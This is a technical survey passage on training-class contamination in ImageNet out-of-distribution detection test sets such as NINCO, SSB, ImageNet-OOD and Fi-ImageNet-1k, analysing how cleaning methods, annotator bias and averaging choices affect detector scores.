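In this field, "contamination" usually means something other than training-class objects in a test set. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of three public collections of brain-tumour scans, looked for duplicate images, patients who appear in both training and test data, and labels that correlate with the source of a scan. To check for that correlation, the audit recommends a test that uses only the file headers, not the images.

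## NINCO and the rules for cleaning image by image

Deleting classes by name cannot remove training-class objects from the background of other images, such as the oranges behind a flying fox. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore looked at every picture when they built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace the test sets they had audited. NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and no image should show an object from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

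### From candidate class to finished set

The team began with a candidate class, usually from someone else's published dataset. The Species dataset supplied 35 of the 64 classes. The other sources include Places, Huang and Li's iNaturalist plants, a collection of food photographs and a collection of indoor objects for nursing homes.

The first step in building NINCO was to check whether each candidate class as a whole overlapped with any ID class, using definitions in WordNet, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. This step deals with categorical contamination, and a single decision can apply to hundreds of images.

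They then went through the surviving classes one image at a time, looking for incidental contamination. Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the annotators saw each image beside the five ID classes that a vision transformer ranked as most likely. If the list included "pole", for example, they knew to look for a pole. They removed every image with a visible ID object and every image they had doubts about.

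Removing doubtful images makes sense because a contaminated image left in the test is an error for every later user, while discarding a clean one by mistake loses only a single image, and there are usually more. But doubtful images are probably also harder than average for a detector, so a set without them may be somewhat easier than the pictures a system would meet in use.

### An image must fit no keyword

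An ImageNet class is a WordNet synset, so its name is often a list of synonyms, such as "orangutan, orang, orangutang, *Pongo pygmaeus*". The synonyms should all mean the same thing, but sometimes one is broader than another. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it fits none of the synonyms for any ID class.

The Sumatran orangutan shows why this matters. *Pongo pygmaeus* is the Bornean species, and the Sumatran one is *Pongo abelii*, so someone who went by the Latin name would call a Sumatran orangutan OOD. But it is plainly an orangutan, and a classifier that labels it "orangutan" is right. One matching keyword is enough to make it ID. (Zoologists used to treat the two as a single species, which is probably how the Latin name came to stand beside the general one.)

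The nearest ID class to an elephant seal is "sea lion", but the keyword does not fit because sea lions belong to the eared seal family and elephant seals to the earless one. The rule therefore makes an elephant seal OOD, even if it looks like a sea lion to a casual observer. This is defensible, but it relies on the training images following the same definition. If ImageNet's labellers put some elephant seals under "sea lion", the classifier learned to label elephant seals as sea lions and would be marked wrong for doing so in the test.

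Fur seals are even closer to sea lions, since both are eared seals. NINCO includes a fur seal, and the classifiers in the 2023 tests confused it with the sea lion. ImageNet-1K separates more than a hundred breeds of dog, so fine distinctions are part of its task, though a user might think this one too fine to expect of a classifier.

The keyword rule also removes "police dog", since most of its pictures show German shepherds, which are an ID class. Keeping only the other breeds would save few pictures, because Rottweilers, bloodhounds and malinois are ID classes too.

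Alley cats are less clear-cut. ImageNet-1K has five classes of domestic cat: tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian. A striped alley cat is a tabby and therefore ID. A plain black one arguably fits none of the five, but few people would want to claim that it is something the classifier has never seen. The rule about doubtful images excludes it, so NINCO cannot be used to test how a detector treats black cats, and it is hard to say how a detector should treat them.

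### Why the team did not filter automatically

Bitterwolf and colleagues object that it is circular to clean an OOD test set by running a classifier over the candidate images and deleting each one in which it confidently finds an ID class. This would take minutes, far less time than inspecting thousands of images by hand. But a program that can reliably separate images with ID objects from images without them is an OOD detector, and the test set is meant to measure whether detectors can do that.

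Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidate images show an ID object. The filter classifies 240 of them as familiar, along with 140 of the 700 clean images, and the builder deletes all 380. Of the 620 images left, 60 are contaminated, so contamination has fallen from 30% to just under 10%, but the test set has also lost a fifth of its clean images.

The filter's false positive rate on clean images was 20%. On the new set, at the same threshold, it is zero, because the builder has deleted every image the filter got wrong. The new set also favours other detectors that make similar mistakes. Suppose two equally good detectors each accept 175 of the 700 clean images, or 25%. If the first shares 100 of its errors with the filter, only 75 of them remain among the 560 clean images left, and its rate drops to 13%. If the second makes its errors independently of the filter, it loses about 35 of them and its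 rate stays at 25%.

The objection is weaker when the filter is a network that nobody will test on the set, but it still applies because networks trained on the same ImageNet pictures tend to share mistakes. It does not apply to a program that only suggests images for a person to judge, as long as the person really judges them.

### The effect of showing annotators a model's guesses

NINCO's annotators made their own decisions, but they could see a model's predictions while deciding, which could have biased them in two ways.

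An annotator may overlook an ID object that is missing from the vision transformer's five guesses. The contaminated images left in the set would then mostly be ones in which the transformer did not recognise the object. The test counts it as correct when a detector using that transformer rejects such an image, and as an error when another network recognises the object.

An annotator may also believe a wrong guess and remove a clean image. This removes images that the transformer mistakes for an ID class, which hides its errors. Both biases therefore favour the network that supplied the guesses, and probably similar networks. Several of the classifiers the team later tested are vision transformers.

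The fur seal class suggests that the second bias was limited. A model that mistakes fur seals for sea lions would have repeatedly put "sea lion" on the list, yet the annotators kept the class. The effect of the first bias has an upper limit, because contamination shifts FPR95 by $p(a-f)$, which is at most $p$. If the annotators missed an ID object in 2% of the images, no detector's FPR95 is off by more than 2 points. It would be simple to measure either bias directly by having a second group sort a few hundred of the original candidates without seeing the guesses. Annotators in 2026 had more help from models, so the same check would be useful for their work.

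### A known object beside an unknown one

A more basic objection to the rule is that a picture of an unknown animal beside some oranges has no obvious right answer. NINCO excludes all such pictures, whereas in the older test sets the detector was supposed to reject them.

What a detector should do depends on its use. Someone sorting holiday photographs by content would want this one filed under "orange". A biologist who wants a camera trap to report unfamiliar species needs the detector to flag the same picture, despite the oranges. A captioning program may omit or misname an unknown object anywhere in the scene, so *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (2022) counts such scenes as OOD. Its test set has 4,067 photographs of objects in their natural surroundings, from 38 classes absent from the training data. The paper also uses a second version, cropped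 so that each image shows only the unknown object.

A detector accepts or rejects an image as a whole. If it accepts a picture of a bat with oranges, it is right about the oranges and wrong about the bat. Whichever verdict the test treated as correct, it would penalise a detector suited to some other use. This seems a good reason to leave mixed pictures out of a general benchmark.

It is a weaker reason for not testing them at all. Ordinary photographs often show several things, and a detector with an excellent score on NINCO could behave in almost any way when a known and an unknown object appear together. A benchmark could keep the mixed pictures in a separate group and report how many of them each detector accepts, without treating a high or low number as better. Users could then pick a detector that behaves the way they need. Filters for object detectors mostly avoid this problem because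 they score each box separately, so they can accept the oranges and reject the bat.

### Judging the detector by the classifier's mistakes

Some researchers would settle the matter by redefining the detector's task. As Yang and colleagues describe it, these researchers count an image as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and OOD if it does not, so the detector should detect the classifier's errors, whatever their cause. Under this approach, called failure detection, the detector should reject a blurred German shepherd that the classifier labels a malinois, although both breeds are training classes. Under the usual approach, which Yang and colleagues call new-class detection, the detector should accept it.

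Whether the vision transformer or the ResNet-50 handled the flying fox photograph correctly depends on the standard:

| Standard | Vision transformer, accepts as "orange" | ResNet-50, rejects "squirrel monkey" |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every image with an unknown object | Wrong | Right |
| Accept every image with a known object | Right | Wrong |
| Accept an image only if the classifier's answer is correct | Right | Right |

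The third standard gives the most sensible result here, because a user would want to see the answer "orange" but not "squirrel monkey".

Failure detection still requires cleaning, however. "Orange" can count as a correct answer only if somebody knows that the picture contains oranges, which is not clear from the label "flying fox". In practice, failure detection tests skip this check. Yang and colleagues, who score detectors under both definitions, treat the classifier's answer on every image from a new class as incorrect. If the flying fox photograph got into such a test, "orange" would still count as a failure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ID contamination breaks an assumption behind both kinds of test.

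Failure detection also makes it harder to compare classifiers. Each classifier makes its own mistakes, so the images that the detector should reject differ too, and nobody can publish a fixed list of them. Some users also want only new classes. A team collecting unfamiliar objects to add to its training data has little use for a detector that mostly returns blurred photos of dogs and other known classes.

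The choice of definition can change which detector scores best. On OpenImage-O, averaged over 13 networks, Yang and colleagues found an AUROC of 88.9% for ViM and 84.6% for MSP when the task was to detect new classes. When the detectors also had to reject misclassified ImageNet images, MSP scored higher, with 90.0% to ViM's 88.7%. This is not very surprising, since MSP tends to be low when the classifier gives two known classes similar probabilities.

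*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls OOD detection and failure prediction complementary, assesses them jointly, and introduces SURE+, a classifier that combines methods developed for each. A joint assessment still needs images that really are OOD, so it benefits from careful cleaning as much as a test of OOD detection alone does.

### The cleaned samples of the older sets

Besides the NINCO dataset, the public repository of Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein contains the 2,715 clean images left over from their audit of eleven older test sets. Anyone with a published score on Species or Places can rerun the detector on the clean images from the audited sample and see how much of the score came from ID objects. The repository also includes a file with most of the paper's results, so readers can look up a detector's results on a single NINCO class without running any model.

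These samples are useful for checking old results but less useful as a benchmark. The clean sample of Places has 153 images for the original 50 categories, or about three per category, which is too few to show which kinds of scene detectors misjudge. If a detector accepts 30% of those images, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Pooling all 2,715 images reduces the margin to below 2 points, but it gives the most weight to the sets that had the least contamination.

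The clean images also keep any other peculiarities of the sets they came from. For example, a ResNet-50 classified those from ImageNet-O with high confidence. NINCO was meant to allow a closer diagnosis. Its download also includes 17 "unit tests", each with 400 synthetic images, which show whether a detector also fails on much simpler input.

### Sixty-four classes chosen by hand

NINCO's classes average about 92 images and range from 31 to 176. If a detector accepts half of the images in a class, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points for the smallest class and 7 for the largest. A result for a single class can therefore show that a detector performs very poorly on fur seals, but it cannot distinguish two detectors that are 5 points apart on them.

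The number of classes limits the overall score more than the number of images does. Suppose that a detector's FPR95 varies from class to class with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over 64 classes then has a 95% margin of

$$1.96 \times \frac{20}{\sqrt{64}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

as an estimate for unfamiliar classes of the same general kind. More pictures of the same 64 things would not reduce that part of the uncertainty. A comparison between two detectors is more precise, because both face the same classes and tend to find the same ones hard.

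Even this margin holds only if the 64 classes are roughly a random sample, which they are not. The team picked classes they could confidently rule OOD, and more than half came from Species. A detector that is good with unfamiliar animals, plants and fungi will do well on NINCO, but it may not do as well with unfamiliar tools or furniture.

Two ways of averaging are also in use. Let class $c$ have $n_c$ images, of which the detector accepts a share $f_c$. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute the score for each class and report the mean, which gives every class equal weight. Many programs simply pool the images, which gives every image equal weight:

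$$\text{per class: } \frac{1}{64}\sum_c f_c \qquad\qquad \text{per image: } \frac{1}{5879}\sum_c n_c f_c$$

In the per-class mean, an image from the smallest class counts almost six times as much as one from the largest. If those were the only two classes, and a detector accepted 25 of the 31 images in the smallest and 44 of the 176 in the largest, its FPR95 would be 53% when averaged by class and 33% when pooling the images. Over all 64 classes, the differences mostly cancel out. PyTorch-OOD is a software library for testing detectors, and its developers note in *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco* that pooled results differ slightly from the published ones. One detector's small lead over another may still be an artefact if the two scores come from papers that averaged differently.

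The gap can be wider when OOD is the positive class, because the threshold then depends on the OOD images. Computing FPR95 class by class therefore uses 64 thresholds, while pooling uses one.

Yang and colleagues also argue that NINCO has few images and few classes, and that its builders collected images differently from ImageNet's builders. Photographs of restaurant dishes or nursing-home furniture may therefore differ from ImageNet's in style as well as subject, which could help some detectors more than others. Checking each image for ID objects does not remove these differences in style.

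## Test sets drawn from ImageNet's own images

Researchers can avoid possible differences in style between NINCO's photographs and ImageNet's by taking OOD images from ImageNet-21K, but its classes overlap and it has only one label per image. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded from their audit that researchers cannot build a clean and difficult test set from those labels without also checking the images. Yang and colleagues agree that the older sets were contaminated, but they also worry about hidden covariate shifts in sets such as NINCO and OpenImage-O, so they built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K.

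*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also raises the problem of covariate shift and proposes ImageNet-X, which splits the ImageNet-1K classes evenly into ID and OOD sets. For example, "dalmatian" is ID and "Great Pyrenees" is OOD. Few ImageNet-1K classes include one another, so this split should avoid most categorical contamination. It cannot prevent incidental contamination, because a third of the ImageNet-1K validation images show objects of more than one class.

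### Choosing classes by their distance in WordNet

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) because existing open-set tests were small and had no clear definition of a new class. For the ImageNet part, they measured how far each candidate class $u$ lies from the ID classes $c_1, \dots, c_{1000}$. They counted the steps between two classes in the WordNet hierarchy, $d(u, c_k)$, and added up the counts:

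$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u, c_k)$$

They sorted the candidates by this total and chose 1,000 distant classes for SSB-easy and 1,000 close ones for SSB-hard, with 50,000 images in each. Later users seem to have dropped a few classes, since *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes SSB-hard as 49,000 images in 980 classes. Dropping 20 classes cannot have removed the contamination, which affects about 42% of the images.

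The total may be a reasonable measure of difficulty, but it offers little protection against contamination. Whether a class overlaps with an ID class depends on its nearest neighbours in the hierarchy, while $D(u)$ depends on all 1,000 distances. Suppose that $u$ is a subtype of an ID class $c$ and lies directly below it. In a tree, every path from $u$ to an ID class goes through $c$, so each distance is one step longer than it is from $c$:

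$$D(u) = D(c) + 1000$$

By this measure, a rainbow lorikeet is farther from the ID classes than a lorikeet is, even though it is a kind of lorikeet and "lorikeet" is an ID class. The total distance can't be used to identify such a class as unsuitable, because the distance to the nearest ID class barely affects the total. If the average distance is 15 steps, moving the nearest ID class from one step away to ten changes the total from 15,000 to 15,009.

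The total also tends to grow with a class's depth in the hierarchy, and a subtype of an ID class is always deeper than the ID class itself. This could help explain why the audit found more ID objects in SSB-easy than in SSB-hard, the opposite of what the names suggest, though the audit did not investigate the cause.

Using the smallest of the 1,000 distances would have identified direct subtypes of ID classes, such as the rainbow lorikeet. It would still have missed "police dog", which WordNet does not connect to the German shepherd. Distances between class names also cannot show that a picture of a table knife contains a plate. None of the 2,000 class names in SSB is on the ID list, as Vaze and colleagues intended, but the photographs can still contain objects from ID classes.

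### Results on the Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues used the benchmark to compare the maximum logit, the classifier's largest output before softmax, with ARPL, a method that trains the network to represent what each class is not. The maximum logit reached an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy half and 72.8% on the hard half, and ARPL reached 79.3% and 74.0%. Both methods scored between 5 and 6 points lower on the hard half. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 had a much smaller effect, lowering AUROC by about 0.6 points.

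The true effect of semantic distance is probably larger than the measured effect, because contamination most likely lowered scores on the easy half more than on the hard half. The best results for EVA02-L in 2026 differed much more between the two halves after the ID objects were removed.

Vaze and colleagues' other main finding was that networks that classify known classes more accurately are also better at detecting unknown ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlation was 1.00 on the easy half and 0.99 on the hard half. Across all the architectures they tried, it was 0.63 and 0.88. Contamination could weaken the correlation by penalising accurate networks, and the correlation across all architectures is weaker on the more contaminated half. But Vaze and colleagues think the correlation is weaker across all architectures than among ResNets because the architectures vary, and the near-perfect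 correlation among ResNets suggests that contamination did not matter much for them.

Contamination is a bigger problem for Wang and colleagues' later use of the benchmark. They used SSB to test semantic shift alone, and blurred, noisy or artistic versions of ID classes to test covariate shift. An SSB image that shows an ID object may have no semantic shift, so it belongs in neither test.

### Birds, cars and aircraft

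SSB also has three smaller parts, each made from a dataset of closely related classes. In each one, the classifier learns some of the classes and the rest serve as unknowns:

| Dataset | Known classes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 76 | – | 22 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |

Vaze and colleagues based the difficulty of these unknown classes on visible attributes instead of WordNet. Every bird photograph, for instance, has labels for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They compared species by how often each attribute occurs in them. An unknown species is hard if it shares many attributes with one the classifier has learned.

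The audit covered only the two ImageNet halves, so its figures of 53.4% and 41.6% do not apply to the birds, cars and aircraft. No count has been found for those parts, but contamination is probably much lower. When the ID classes are 100 bird species, only a second bird could contaminate a picture, not a plate or a pole in the background. The risk is higher for cars, because a street scene can easily include another car.

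Vaze and colleagues did try to avoid a different overlap in these datasets. Researchers usually pretrain networks for such tasks on ImageNet, which would have exposed the network to some of the supposedly unknown birds and cars. The team pretrained theirs on Places instead, without labels.

### The filters behind ImageNet-OOD

ImageNet-OOD is an attempt to clean a set drawn from ImageNet-21K without looking at every picture. Yang and colleagues began with the roughly 11,000 classes in the reduced version of ImageNet-21K and cut them down in several steps:

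| Step | Example of a problem it addresses | Classes left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ID classes, everything above or below them in WordNet, and all organisms | "Frozen dessert" includes the ID class "ice cream" | 5,074 |
| Keep only classes that share a direct parent with an ID class | Too many pairs of classes to compare by eye | 2,874 |
| Compare these with their ID neighbours and choose the distinct ones | A viola looks like a violin | 1,000 |
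| Remove classes that a broader reading of an ID class would cover, and remaining look-alikes | An aqualung nearly always appears on a scuba diver | 637 |

The set excludes all organisms because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. For example, WordNet places "herbivore" neither above nor below "cattle", although cattle are herbivores. Police dogs and alley cats are excluded for the same reason. As a result, the set has almost no animals, although animals make up about 400 of the 1,000 ID classes.

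In the second step, the team compared only classes with the same direct parent, such as "microwave" and "coffee maker", which are both kitchen appliances, because comparing all 5,074 candidates with the 1,000 ID classes would have required more than five million comparisons. This left 13,831 pairs. The team assumed that classes in different branches would rarely be confusable. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are an exception. They are in different branches because one is equipment and the other is a person, and the team caught the problem only in a later check.

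The last step uses a broader reading because a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to distinguish animals from vehicles. It is then unclear whether a cat is new to it. Yang and colleagues widened each ID class by moving it up the hierarchy to one level below the first ancestor it shares with another ID class, and excluded candidates that fell within the widened class. This is stricter than the usual definition of OOD, under which a cat is a new class for that classifier.

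### How clean ImageNet-OOD is

The ImageNet-OOD team spent 20 hours choosing classes, using random samples of 50 images, and another 6 hours on a final review. According to their appendix, the final review covered the 1,000 images that a ResNet-50 placed closest to ImageNet-1K validation images, about 3% of the 31,807 images in the finished set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that the team inspected every image, but the appendix does not describe such an inspection.

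The filters should therefore have removed most categorical contamination but may have left much of the incidental kind. A ResNet-50 is unlikely to place a picture near the ID images because of a small object in the background, so the final review would usually have missed it. Some of the 637 classes also look risky because their pictures may contain objects from ImageNet-1K classes. A picture of a call centre is likely to show desks, monitors and keyboards, a picture of a volleyball net may include a volleyball, and a picture of a pizzeria may well include a pizza.

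The organism filter also missed some classes. The published list includes "astronaut", "nurse", "fireman" and "beekeeper", although WordNet counts people as organisms. A photograph of a beekeeper often shows bees or a beehive, which are ID classes.

We found no contamination rate for ImageNet-OOD. Someone could estimate it in a day or two by inspecting 400 random images, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for the older sets.

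### Why the newer detectors lost their lead

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. These are the average AUROCs on OpenImage-O, which comes from another photo collection, and on ImageNet-OOD:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
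| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH-B, which deletes or simplifies most of the network's feature values before computing a score, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but scores 0.3 points lower than MSP on ImageNet-OOD. ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but has no lead on ImageNet-OOD. The best detector on ImageNet-OOD, which uses the angle between an image's features and the classifier's weights, beats MSP by only 0.9 points.

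Cleaning cannot explain much of this, because OpenImage-O was already nearly clean. The audit found ID objects in 4.9% of its sample. Using the AUROC formula for contaminated sets, and writing $\Delta A$ and $\Delta C$ for ASH-B's lead over MSP on the clean and the contaminated images, the observed lead is

$$0.951\,\Delta A + 0.049\,\Delta C = 5.5 \text{ points}$$

ASH-B would still lead by 4.8 to 6.8 points on the clean images even if the two detectors differed by 20 points, in either direction, on the contaminated ones. Removing contamination from the older ImageNet test sets usually widened the better detector's lead, so cleaning is unlikely to explain why a lead would disappear.

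That leaves two explanations, which the comparison does not separate. ImageNet-OOD may have less covariate shift, as its builders intended, or its classes may be closer in meaning to the ID classes, since each shares a direct parent with an ID class. In the second case, ASH-B and ViM may simply be better at rejecting things that are very different from the training classes. A fair test would use the same classes from both sources, for example by comparing photographs of staplers from ImageNet with those from Open Images.

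Yang and colleagues give more direct evidence that the newer detectors respond to covariate shift. They compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of ID classes. To control for how unusual the images look, they divided each dataset into 100 groups by visual distance from the ImageNet-1K images, measured with a network trained on other photographs without labels. At the same distance, ViM, ReAct and the energy score were better at rejecting the renditions than at rejecting the new classes. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

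The practical cost appears in another of their measurements. They set each threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected:

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet images | Renditions | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |

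ViM rejects 85% of the blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images that the classifier labelled correctly. A system that used ViM would discard many correct classifications in bad weather or when the camera lens was dirty.

The detectors were also tested on networks with random weights, which have learned no classes. A sound detector should then score close to 50%, and the detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD. But they rejected blurred images and accepted noisy ones more often than chance, so some of their response to style does not depend on training.

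Covariate shift is therefore a plausible reason for much of the lost lead. The images on which the detectors disagree also support this explanation. ViM tended to reject pictures that look like textures, and ASH-B tended to reject pictures that contain text. Yang and colleagues found more such images in OpenImage-O than in ImageNet-OOD. These findings don't show how much of the 5.5 points came from style and how much from semantic distance.

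### Whether the finding holds for other networks

The conclusion that newer detectors barely improve on MSP comes from convolutional networks without extra pretraining. *WeiPer* (2024) reports that, with a vision transformer, the relative Mahalanobis score beats MSP by 3.9 AUROC points on SSB-hard and 9.2 on NINCO.

The two test sets differ in both image source and contamination, but a rough calculation can separate the two effects. If both detectors score the contaminated SSB-hard images equally well, the 3.9-point lead comes entirely from the other 58.4% of the images. The lead on clean images would then be 3.9/0.584, or 6.7 points. Removing the contaminated images would account for a little over half of the increase from 3.9 to 9.2 points, and the different image source for the rest. Nobody has checked whether these detectors do score the contaminated images equally well.

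Any test set drawn from ImageNet-21K has a further problem when it is used to evaluate networks with extra pretraining. Many of these networks were trained on all of ImageNet-21K before being fine-tuned on the 1,000 ID classes, so their training included labelled images of the "unknown" classes. A self-driving car would not have been trained on the unknown objects it meets. Vaze and colleagues noticed that their vision transformer detected unknown classes better than its accuracy would predict, and they pointed to its pretraining as an advantage.

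Results in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* give mixed support for the idea that learning the test classes in pretraining helps on ImageNet-OOD. EVA02-L, which was pretrained with ImageNet-21K labels, has a best FPR95 of 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO. A classifier built on DINOv3, a large network trained without labels, has 38.4% and 18.1%. EVA02-L's smaller gap is what one would expect if learning the classes in pretraining helped it. But a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K also does only slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD than on NINCO (64.1% against 59.4%), so pretraining on the classes cannot fully explain the small gap.

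*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorts ImageNet-21K images into groups by their measured semantic and covariate shifts from ImageNet-1K, in part because class labels can omit objects in the background. This lets a researcher see which kind of shift a detector responds to, although the result depends on how accurate the measurements are.

### Relabelling the ImageNet validation set

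ID test images can have the opposite fault and show no ID object. In a project called ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images. They judged that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 1,886 images (3.8%) showed no object from any ImageNet-1K class.

Seven trained annotators labelled the images, whereas crowd workers had labelled ImageNet originally. They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that each person could concentrate on a few classes at a time. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied its pictures and wrote down what each class contained in practice, which did not always match its name. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

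For each image, an object detector then suggested five boxes, and a model that matches images with text listed the 20 most likely classes, with example pictures of each. Annotators could accept or ignore these suggestions. They marked an object "Not sure" if they were unsure about it, and were supposed to choose "None of ImageNet classes" only when they had no doubt.

In 2020, *Are we done with ImageNet?* also used model predictions to collect new labels, and found that people on average already preferred the models' answers to the original labels. Volkov and colleagues report a more even result with their own trained annotators. On a set of difficult images where GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, disagreed with the annotators, they adopted its answer or added it to theirs about half of the time, and otherwise kept their own unchanged. The team therefore began a second pass in which annotators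 see suggestions from such models, and concluded that people and models together do better than either alone.

As with NINCO, the suggestions may bias annotators towards a model's mistakes, as the team acknowledges. They also warn that a benchmark labelled by models could end up measuring agreement with those models.

### Checking the rejected images again

Fi-ImageNet-1k is an OOD test set made from mislabeled images in ImageNet's validation set. The images went through ImageNet's own collection process and originally had ImageNet-1K labels, so they should have little covariate shift. Its creators started with 2,597 images to which ReImageNet's annotators had assigned no class. This is more than the 1,886 that Volkov and colleagues report, perhaps because the two papers used different versions of the labels.

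For each image, annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, which had to choose an ImageNet-1K class or name something outside the list
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the ID classes that an image-and-text model ranked closest to the picture
- the ID classes that ReImageNet's annotators had often chosen when they corrected the original label

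The last two lists catch different mistakes because one contains classes that the picture resembles and the other contains classes that people tend to confuse with the original label. One picture labeled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, a striped freshwater fish, and the annotators had to compare the picture with every class on both lists.

The protocol had three stages. First, two annotators independently labeled each image OOD, ID or ambiguous. To label an image OOD, they had to name the object and be satisfied that no ID object was visible anywhere. Second, any label they agreed on became final. Third, another annotator joined them to discuss the disputed images, and any image the three could not all agree on counted as ambiguous.

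| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Confirmed OOD | Showing an ID object | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 (43%) | 197 (42%) | 72 (15%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21%) | 765 (36%) | 908 (43%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25%) | 962 (37%) | 980 (38%) |

Only a quarter of the rejected images were clearly out-of-distribution, and more than a third showed an in-distribution object. Even the firm judgment "no ImageNet class" was wrong almost as often as it was right.

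Some of the disagreement may come from different rules. ReImageNet's annotators labelled only objects that stand out at first glance. They had originally tried to label everything, but the results depended on how hard each person searched for objects a few dozen pixels wide. The Fi-ImageNet-1k team excluded an image from the OOD set if an ID object was visible anywhere. The two projects could therefore reach different verdicts on an image with a small mug on a shelf without either making a mistake.

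The second check also suggests that 3.8% is too high an estimate for the share of validation images without an ID object. The 655 images confirmed as OOD make up 1.3% of the validation set. Even if all 980 unresolved images were also OOD, the share would be 3.3%.

### Why detectors accept these images

The 655 images are very hard for current detectors. The best FPR95 for EVA02-L is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, a gap far larger than the sampling error of about 4 points. None of the 30 supervised classifiers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gets below 64.4% on these images.

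Much of the difficulty comes from how the images were selected, because people had already judged every one of them to belong to an ID class. More than half show something closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. Others are more loosely connected to their label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

The training images may contain the same mistakes. ReImageNet covers only the validation set, so the number of mistakes in the training set is unknown, but if 1.3% of the roughly 1.28 million training images were also OOD, that would be about 17,000 images. A classifier trained on tayras labelled as weasels might therefore accept another tayra as in-distribution. The test would count this as an error, but the training labels would be partly responsible.

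The images contain enough information for a much better result. Some models compare an image with written class names, and a detector can give them a second list of names for things outside the ID classes. The best of these models reached an FPR95 of 51.3% with names that GPT-5.4 generated, and 6.0% with the correct names of the 522 OOD classes, which no real user would have. The 51.3% may be slightly too low, because GPT-5.4 also described the images to the annotators, and its vocabulary could have influenced which objects they were able to name.

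## Which test sets published work uses now

Researchers usually test a new detector on the same sets as competing detectors, so a contaminated set can stay in use long after someone has found the training-class objects in it.

### The OpenOOD benchmark

Many papers take their test sets from OpenOOD. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues chose five test sets and divided them into a hard group ("near-OOD") and an easy group ("far-OOD"). The last column gives the audit's estimates.

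| Test set | Group | Share showing an ID object |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 41.6% |
| NINCO | Near | Checked image by image |
| Textures | Far | 20.0% to 25.6%, depending on the version |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 2.5% |

The list leaves out Places, SUN and Species, so anyone who follows it avoids the two most contaminated sets in the audit. Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how badly detectors did on them, because they found it hard to define nearness for 1,000 such varied classes. Contamination makes a set look harder, so it may be part of the reason SSB-hard is in the near group, although SSB-hard is still fairly hard after cleaning.

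The choice of sets seems stable. OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), includes a ranking for ImageNet-1K. The list in OpenOOD's code repository matches the paper. A later copy of that list on Gitpedia adds only ImageNet-ES, and lists it as a source of unusual-looking in-distribution images. PyTorch-OOD, a separate software library, offers the same five sets.

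SSB-hard and NINCO still share the near-OOD group, and papers often report one score for both. *ICONIC-444*, for example, reports near-OOD AUROCs of 51% to 81% for ImageNet. If the two sets count equally, images with ID objects carry about 21% of the weight in such a score. Pooling the images instead raises that share to 37%, because SSB-hard has 49,000 images and NINCO has 5,879.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny-ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They had a list of images to delete because those sets had been sorted image by image for SC-OOD, whereas the audit had sorted only 400 images from SSB-hard. This probably explains why they cleaned sets with 12% and 4% contamination but kept all of SSB-hard.

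The CIFAR-100 test may still include images of CIFAR-100 objects. Zhang and colleagues say they use the same far-OOD group for it as for CIFAR-10, but the SC-OOD team had counted 2,727 Places365 images as ID for CIFAR-100. If the benchmark leaves out only the 1,305 images that overlap with CIFAR-10, at least 1,422 of the remaining 35,195 (4%) show a CIFAR-100 object.

### A small sample of recent papers

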